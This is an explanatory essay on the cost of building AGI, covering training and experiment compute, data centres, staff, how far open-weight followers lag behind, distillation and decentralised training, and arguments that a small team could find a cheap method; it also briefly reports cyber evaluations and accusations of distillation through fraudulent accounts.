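Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a method from 1969, and Claude worked out crucial steps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he says he isn't yet an expert in those parts. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understands the proof. That may change, since Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports.

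### How the proofs bear on the critics' arguments

The Riemann proof shows where LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fails. Even at a rate of one uncorrected mistake per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of containing none. The system must have found and fixed its mistakes, which it could do because Lean rejected every faulty step. The argument may still hold for work that has no comparable automatic check, such as writing a business plan.

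The proofs are also evidence against the idea that language models only recombine what they have read, at least in any sense that would stop them from doing research. Both of the most famous results built on earlier human work, but so do most human proofs. Marcus can reply that a neural network paired with a proof checker is the kind of hybrid he has been recommending. That defends his theory, but it doesn't support anyone who took the theory to mean that current AI companies were on the wrong path. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how its internal model differs from earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell whether building the model required a new idea.

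The Navier–Stokes work does less to weaken the argument that current methods lack some necessary abilities. The agents worked for under four days, so they didn't need to remember what they learned for months, and they could share it in the 2.7 million messages they exchanged. They also did only part of a mathematician's job. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and, for now, doesn't teach mathematicians much. An AI that outperformed nine in ten professional mathematicians at their whole job would also have to explain its ideas to colleagues and students.

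### Whether the critics have changed their minds

LeCun hasn't changed his view. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and in January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Marcus also still denies that AGI is close. Neither man's position rests on mathematics, so both can accept the autumn's proofs without changing their minds. However, LeCun's argument about errors now needs an exception for work that a machine can check.

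Karpathy later changed his mind about one part of his case, coding, where a program can be run and tested. In the October 2025 interview he had been dismissive of AI agents, including those that write code. By January 2026 he reported that he had gone within weeks from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. He didn't offer a new date for AGI with this revision.

The clearest change is at ARC Prize, where Chollet reviewed the article on Astra before publication. The foundation had predicted that AI would still need more attempts than people to learn an unfamiliar game, and it now says this was wrong. It calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself, neither of which has a fixed set of rules to discover.

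## The view that only large organisations can build AGI

Some people think that only a few very large organisations can build AGI, whenever it comes. They argue that building it takes several expensive things at once: a huge training run, many experiments to find out what to train, chips to run the finished model, power for the chips, scarce researchers and costly data. A university or start-up might manage one or two of these but would lack the rest.

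### The price of a final training run

Anyone who knows how much computation a training run uses can estimate its cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the computation by the speed the chips actually reach and multiply the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. The largest runs of 2025, for example, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable average.

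- chip-seconds: (5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹²
- chip-hours: 1.25 × 10¹² ÷ 3,600 ≈ 350 million
- cost at $2 per chip-hour: about $700 million

With 100,000 chips, the run would take nearly five months.

At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the computation in the example would cost between about $520 million and just over $1 billion. How much of the chips' speed is used can affect the cost more than the rental price does. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than learning from text. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning. If half of the computation were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, the cost would rise to about $1.7 billion.

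An estimate for a real model gives a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost roughly $400 million using the middle of those ranges.

Almost no university or start-up can afford such sums, but a medium-sized government or a large bank can. If the final training run were the only expense, dozens of organisations could afford to try. The argument that only a few developers can build AGI therefore depends on the other costs.

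### Experiments cost more than final runs

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing from reports of documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models and about $5 billion on research and development (R&D). Only 9.6% of the R&D money, or roughly $480 million, went on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models write themselves), basic research and models that were never released. Headlines about cheap models, such as those from China's DeepSeek, usually leave out these other costs.

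Denain and Wu then looked at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The last column of the table is the $700 million from the worked example divided by each company's share, which gives what the total R&D computing bill would be at that share.

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs | R&D bill if the final runs cost $700 million |
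|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $7.3 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $5.7 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.1 billion |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. The documents dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter. They also gave research computing as $1 billion "amortized", or spread out in the accounts, over several years. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion. Without that adjustment, final runs would have taken 12% of the total. OpenAI's audited accounts, which Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* made public, are consistent with either figure, since they put total R&D costs at $7.81 billion in 2024.

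The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

A company that follows the leaders can read their papers, hear rumours, train on their models' outputs, or simply learn that something is possible. Epoch AI concludes that such copying isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip most experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and without its video models MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% as well. Copying also helps poorer developers less than it seems to, because richer ones copy too, especially from models whose parameters are public.

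The newest breakdown comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. At most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, so we can't tell from it whether the 2024 split between them still holds. Internal use also makes the 66% harder to interpret, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

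TechSpot reports that OpenAI's total R&D costs also rose, to $19.18 billion in 2025, two and a half times the 2024 figure. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power.

### The cost of running the model

A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), it secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. This was the main reason it returned to an operating loss. Its revenue growth also slowed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue struggles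 to get enough chips, a small one will presumably struggle more.

AGI would probably make the problem more acute, since much of its value would come from running many copies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, if each uses a leading model. The upper figure is about the size of the American workforce. An organisation with a tenth of those chips could run 3 to 17 million agents. A start-up with a hundred-thousandth of them could run 330 to 1,710, which would still be a useful staff. Epoch AI thinks the same chips could run billions of agents with efficient open models, so the start-up could run far more if such models became good enough.

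### Chips, buildings and electricity

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824. Epoch AI infers some of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

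Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so electricity is a small part of the expense. But it is difficult to get a city's worth of electricity to one place, which takes permits, grid connections or a private power station.

The table shows how quickly the leaders are expanding. The computing capacity figure comes from Epoch AI (2026), the record's growth rate comes from a separate Epoch AI dataset, and the capital spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An "H100-equivalent" is the peak computing power of one H100 chip.

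| Measure | Recent or planned level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, by power | 1,037 megawatts | Microsoft plans a site of 2,263 megawatts for 2028 |
| Largest single site, by computing capacity | 1.8 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2 when complete) | The record doubles every seven months |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion in the year | Quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023; over $1 trillion expected in 2027 |
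| OpenAI's compute spending | About $50 billion planned for 2026 | Threefold a year |
| Anthropic's compute spending | $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Fourfold a year |

At these rates, a developer that stops adding hardware soon falls far behind. In September 2024, the largest site in the world had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A developer with that much hardware today would have about 5% of the computing power of the completed Colossus 2. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, that hardware would cost about $80 billion.

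Money may not be enough to build AGI either. Huawei is one of China's largest companies, but it makes its own AI chips because American export controls keep it from buying the best ones. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The leaders, by contrast, have so far raised the money they need. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop them in the near term. In November 2025 Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year and planned $50 billion of infrastructure. By the following autumn it had raised $141.1 billion in total and signed computing contracts worth about $895 billion, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*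 (2026) then offered investors about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

Anthropic is also a partial counterexample. It was founded in 2021, so a new company can evidently become one of the very large organisations within five years. But it had help from companies that were already enormous. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. Those two companies and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A newcomer without such backers would have to persuade others to lend it tens of billions of dollars before it had much to sell.

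### Staff, data and training environments

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Computing accounted for $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion operating costs over the first nine months of the year. Staff cost less than computing, since they accounted for only part of the remaining $15.7 billion, much of which went on other expenses such as fees to partners.

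Few people have trained models at the largest scale. Those who have know which problems appear only on 100,000 chips and what to do when a training run starts to go wrong in its third month, and few papers explain this. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers with ambitious ideas also want the chips to try them, so developers with more computing power can recruit better people, who then make better use of it.

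Data used to be the cheapest part of building a model because developers took most of it from the public internet. They now also pay for expert-written examples and for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An accounting environment might contain an invented company's ledgers, its software and some hidden errors, along with a program that checks whether the model found the errors. Developers need thousands of these environments for different kinds of work. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That month Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

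Such sums are small compared with the leaders' computing bills but far more than most start-ups can afford. Large developers also have customers, which money can't easily buy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers have to learn much from real workplaces, companies whose AI is used in thousands of them have an advantage over a small laboratory. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the leaders learn this way, partly because many business customers don't allow developers to train on their data.

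### The gap between universities and companies

A lack of computing power has limited the research that capable university researchers can do. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs the most computation, especially work on large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly studied models trained and released by companies instead of training their own.

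The gap has probably widened since then. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. In the next edition, Stanford HAI (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Academics who can't afford to build such a model therefore can't study in detail how one was built.

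Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, which was large for a university. The run in the worked example needs about 350 million chip-hours, which would take that cluster about 130 years.

Universities still contribute ideas, and companies follow the academic literature closely. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, for example, developed much of the method behind today's image generators. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, or the reverse. An academic who invents a method often has to wait for a company to test it on large models, and the company may not publish the result.

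### Whether AGI needs what the leaders spend

Leading developers spend these amounts, but AGI may not require them. There are several reasons to think a developer that spent much less might still build it.

The cloud companies' capital spending is a poor guide to the cost of developing AGI, because much of it serves customers. Their $770 billion pays for data centres that many other businesses use, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of it goes on leases and power contracts for later years and on maintaining existing systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The developers' own budgets are a much better guide. Serving paying customers accounted for roughly a quarter of computing costs at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in early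 2026, so most of that spending went on other things.

Other spending makes development faster. The training run that takes 100,000 chips nearly five months would take the completed Colossus 2 about eight days, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. Both runs would use the same amount of computation, so the rent would be roughly the same. A developer with a third of the leader's chips could run a year of the leader's experiments in three years, probably for less money because chips get cheaper. The delay might be shorter, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones however many chips are available.

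Some of the R&D money also goes on products that AGI may not need. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 included Sora Turbo, which makes videos. In Denain and Wu's middle estimate, a single video model accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Rival companies also repeat each other's experiments because they keep the results secret. A better model doesn't always need a larger run, either. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, though it regards this as an exception and expects runs to grow again.

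People who think the spending is necessary can reasonably reply that these companies would not buy experiment compute unless it helped. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, who wanted more computing power than it could supply. It still put about two-thirds of its computing into training, research and internal use. Further sales might have earned less per dollar than the average, but Anthropic evidently gave up a lot of revenue for its research. MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less money to waste, also spent most of their R&D computing budgets on things other than final training runs.

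This reply shows that experiments are useful, but not that AGI requires so many of them. If $5 billion of experiments would lead to AGI, and $10 billion would get there six months sooner, a company that expects to earn an extra $50 billion by being first should spend the $10 billion. A rival that spent $5 billion would still build AGI, six months later.

How far behind a poorer developer falls depends on how research output varies with computing power. In Kwa's model, output is proportional to C^ζ when labour is fixed, where C is computing power and ζ is a number between zero and one that nobody knows precisely. For a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power:

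- if ζ = 0.5, research goes at 0.01^0.5 = 1/10 of the leader's speed
- if ζ = 0.8, it goes at 0.01^0.8 ≈ 1/40 of the leader's speed

A developer with either figure would almost certainly lose a race, but neither figure is zero. But a smooth formula like this may overstate what small developers can do. If AGI depends on a method whose benefits appear only in very large trials, a developer without a large cluster would never discover it, however long it worked. We can't tell from the companies' accounts whether AGI depends on such a method, because they give the total cost of the experiments and not their sizes.

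### First, at scale, or ever

The spending figures best support the claim that a large organisation will build AGI first. The leaders have far more computing power than anyone else, use most of it for research and are increasing it quickly. Someone in a small laboratory might have the decisive idea, but if it became public, the leaders could test it sooner and on larger models. To build AGI first, a small developer would probably need an idea that required little computation, and would have to keep it secret.

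Only large organisations are likely to have enough chips to run AGI at scale, unless it turns out to need very little computing power. They need not be the organisations that trained it. The five leading developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a cloud company or a government could run millions of copies of an AGI if its parameters were public.

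The figures are what companies paid between 2024 and 2026. Costs may fall further, so the figures don't rule out smaller organisations building AGI later. With the same split of spending as OpenAI, a latecomer who had the full recipe and skipped the experiments would pay $700 million for computing instead of $7.3 billion. There is reason to expect a smaller saving in practice, because Z.ai's accounts show that it spent seven-eighths of its R&D computing budget on something other than final runs, even though it was following others.

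## The view that smaller developers can build AGI

People who expect smaller developers to build AGI make two arguments. The first is that followers can reproduce the leading developers' results soon afterwards and for much less money. The second is that somebody will find a method that needs far less computation than today's. A small developer with such a method might not need the leaders at all, but one that reproduces their results can build AGI only after they do.

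### What DeepSeek's models cost

The usual evidence for cheap following is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its V3 model of December 2024 came close to the best American models of the time. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the cost of training it at $5.576 million:

- learning from text: 2,664,000 chip-hours
- learning to handle longer texts: 119,000 chip-hours
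- post-training: 5,000 chip-hours
- total: 2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure is plausible, though some people doubted it. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. At six FLOP per parameter in use per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2,664,000 chip-hours requires an average of 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second from each chip, an ordinary rate for chips of this type. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours using its own formulas.

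V3 also took little compute to train for a model of its quality. As *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out, Meta used eleven times as many chip-hours, on better chips, to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better.

A month later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The company later said this step, which was mostly reinforcement learning, cost $294,000. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported running 512 chips for three weeks on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, at a cost of $530,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the model each company started from.

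DeepSeek said that its $5.576 million figure left out earlier research and trial runs. If the final run made up the same share of research computing as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would be between $25 million and $45 million. The $5.576 million figure is also based on renting the chips, but DeepSeek owned them. At around $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in its cluster would cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total.

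Developers also have to pay staff. Epoch AI estimates that a junior DeepSeek researcher earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Employing 150 people paid in the middle of that range would cost $22 million a year, four times as much as the run. So $5.6 million is roughly what a developer that already had DeepSeek's training recipe, data and staff would pay to repeat the run on rented chips.

Non-profit developers have published fuller accounts. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. It warned that this covered applying its best existing recipe and no substantial new research. Even for a minor stage, teaching the model to follow instructions, the institute tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Together these trials come to about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

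A public institution can afford a training run as large as V3's. Swiss universities trained their Apertus model on newer chips than DeepSeek's, using about 6 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as V3 took. But Apertus is much weaker than V3 on common tests, partly because its makers limited themselves to data they could use legally and openly. In this case, data and know-how were bigger obstacles than money for the final run.

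### How far behind the followers are

Most developers that publish their models' parameters are poorer than the leaders, so the lag of open-weight models is a fair measure of how well followers keep up. Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date when the world's leading model was not significantly better than it. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the ECI many times from random samples of the results. It counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations.

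The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the older model's. Six months also fits better with the average gap of 8 ECI points. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the leaders gain 8 points in a little over six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It tests models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The main network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main network attack, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months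 that AISI found through most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

Tests that developers can't see in advance tend to show a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders on tests it had chosen beforehand. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the model seemed only two months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. By this method, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

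| Measured by | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined in the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

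Developers may train on material that resembles the public tests, which would make their models look better than they are. Part of the difference between public and private test scores could also come from poor hosting. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run open models badly.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. K3 didn't take full control of the target program in any of 41 cases, while the best American models had done so in 20 on average. But K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released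 closed models had managed to finish it. The newest measurement in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, puts open models six to seven months behind on hacking.

How little computation the followers use is more remarkable than their lag. In the data behind Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has an ECI of 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has an ECI of 150 and took around 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten times as much, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

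The followers' models are also becoming useful at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for anything of economic value, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. If lags of this size continue, a follower would build AGI within about a year of the first developer to do so. But all the measurements are of results that a leader had already achieved, so they provide little evidence about whether the followers could have achieved them alone.

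### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation may be one reason the followers need so little computation. A developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains a "student" model on the rest. The student learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. Leading companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

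DeepSeek used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with about 800,000 examples containing some 4 billion tokens. For the student with 14 billion parameters, one pass through this material takes:

- computation: 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- time at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second: about 230 chip-hours
- cost at $2 an hour: under $500

The student scored 94% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with R1's 97%, and 59% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. The $500 distillation achieved these scores because it built on two expensive models, R1 and the student's base model. Alibaba had already used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the base model, nearly 5,000 times as much as the distillation used. At the same prices, that would cost over $2 million, not including the cost of R1.

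Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold if the student model has to keep a broad range of abilities, and by more if it needs only a few. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power without closing it. Smaller student models also perform worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored only 34% on the science test. Reasoning in many settings probably still requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to run for itself.

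Nobody outside the companies knows how much the Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

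Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September. Later press reports said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this, and that Moonshot has previously denied building its models by distillation.

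The accusers have an interest in whether Chinese progress comes from copying. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling chips to China, which look more effective if it does. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* instead argues that distillation contributed little to K3. It credits the model to good work on data, design and training environments, done with far fewer resources than the American companies have.

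Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. If the followers depended on Claude, they should now fall further behind. But they reportedly switched to OpenAI's models, so a steady lag wouldn't prove that they can keep up without distilling other developers' models.

A follower that does depend on distillation can learn only from what a leader makes available. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a distiller would have collected few good examples. A company that built AGI could keep the whole model to itself. Its rivals would know that AGI was possible but would have nothing to distil.

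### Whether the followers are small

Most of the successful followers are small only compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, and it led a group of investors that put about $1 billion into Moonshot in 2024. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money has never limited his company, but the supply of advanced chips does. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, but those two each spent more than $100 million a year. Their record suggests that a company with a few hundred million dollars a year can follow the leaders, but it doesn't show that a university department or a ten-person start-up can.

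Small groups have successfully copied AI systems that were cheap to build. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The academics' version scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original, and took four weeks on 64 chips. DeepMind itself had used only about twice as much computation, so a university could copy AlphaFold 2 quickly without a budget like those behind today's largest language models.

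The smallest developers of language models usually start from a model that someone else has published. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, built INTELLECT-3 in 2025 by further training a base model from Z.ai. This is a cheap way to get a capable system, but it works only while richer companies give their models away. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its parameters.

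### Training spread over many sites

Small developers could also pool their chips. Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates after every training step. A full set of updates for a model with 10 billion parameters is about 40 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes more than five minutes, far longer than the step.

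In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips on three continents by reducing the data that the sites had to exchange. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites averaged their changes. They sent these changes at a quarter of the usual precision, which brought the total reduction in traffic to 400-fold. Nous Research, another start-up, has developed a method in which the sites exchange updates more often but send only the most important parts.

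The table compares such runs with V3 and with the largest runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B is one of the largest runs that anyone has reported finishing over the internet. The entry for Consilience shows Nous Research's 2025 target, not what it completed.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,000 |
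| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, planned) | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (one cluster) | 37 billion in use | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/150 |

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each site can do by itself and send back as text. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, though it again started from a model that Alibaba had trained.

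Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the chip-hours it needs. The 350 million chip-hours in the last section's example would occupy 40,000 H100s for a year, even with no time lost to slow connections. A coalition of governments or universities could conceivably organise this, but it would then count as a large organisation for most purposes. Leading developers can also use better methods for training across sites to join their own data centres together, so these methods don't obviously favour smaller developers.

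### A method that makes AGI cheap

The second argument is that a small developer could build AGI without following anyone else. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, makes it in a 2025 essay on the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Most people in the field came to see this idea as outdated once language models needed enormous data centres. Byrnes still thinks it is the most likely outcome, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.

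Byrnes points out that people invented farming, mathematics and space travel with much the same brains their ancestors used for hunting, and that nobody gave them worked examples from a more advanced species. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a way of learning that works in almost any field, and that researchers have yet to discover it. He also thinks AGI of this kind would need very few chips, based on estimates of how much computation the brain does.

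Byrnes expects that once such a method does anything impressive, reaching superhuman AI will take little further research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. Ten people could do 30 person-years of research in three years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, whose forecast implies millions of person-years for comparable progress. A language model is useful long before it is intelligent, because it starts by imitating what intelligent people have written. A system that had to work everything out from experience might seem unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed people.

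The brain proves that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but the method may still be hard to find. Researchers have looked for it for decades, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to produce it. A method that needs little computing power may also take a lot of computing power to find. Suppose each candidate system needs the equivalent of five years of childhood to learn, and one chip runs it at ten times human speed. Each trial then takes six months, so a team with ten chips can test 20 ideas a year, while a company with 10,000 chips can test 20,000. The small team would find the method first only if its members could tell from theory which few ideas are worth testing, or if the important flaws showed up early in a trial.

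Ilya Sutskever holds a less radical version of this view. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by making them larger. He thinks this approach is becoming less effective and that a lack of ideas now limits progress more than a lack of scale does.

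The problem he most wants to solve is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career because what she learned applies elsewhere.

Sutskever also argues that important ideas have needed little computation to test. In 2012 he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the network that began the current AI boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. The first published version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days of training.

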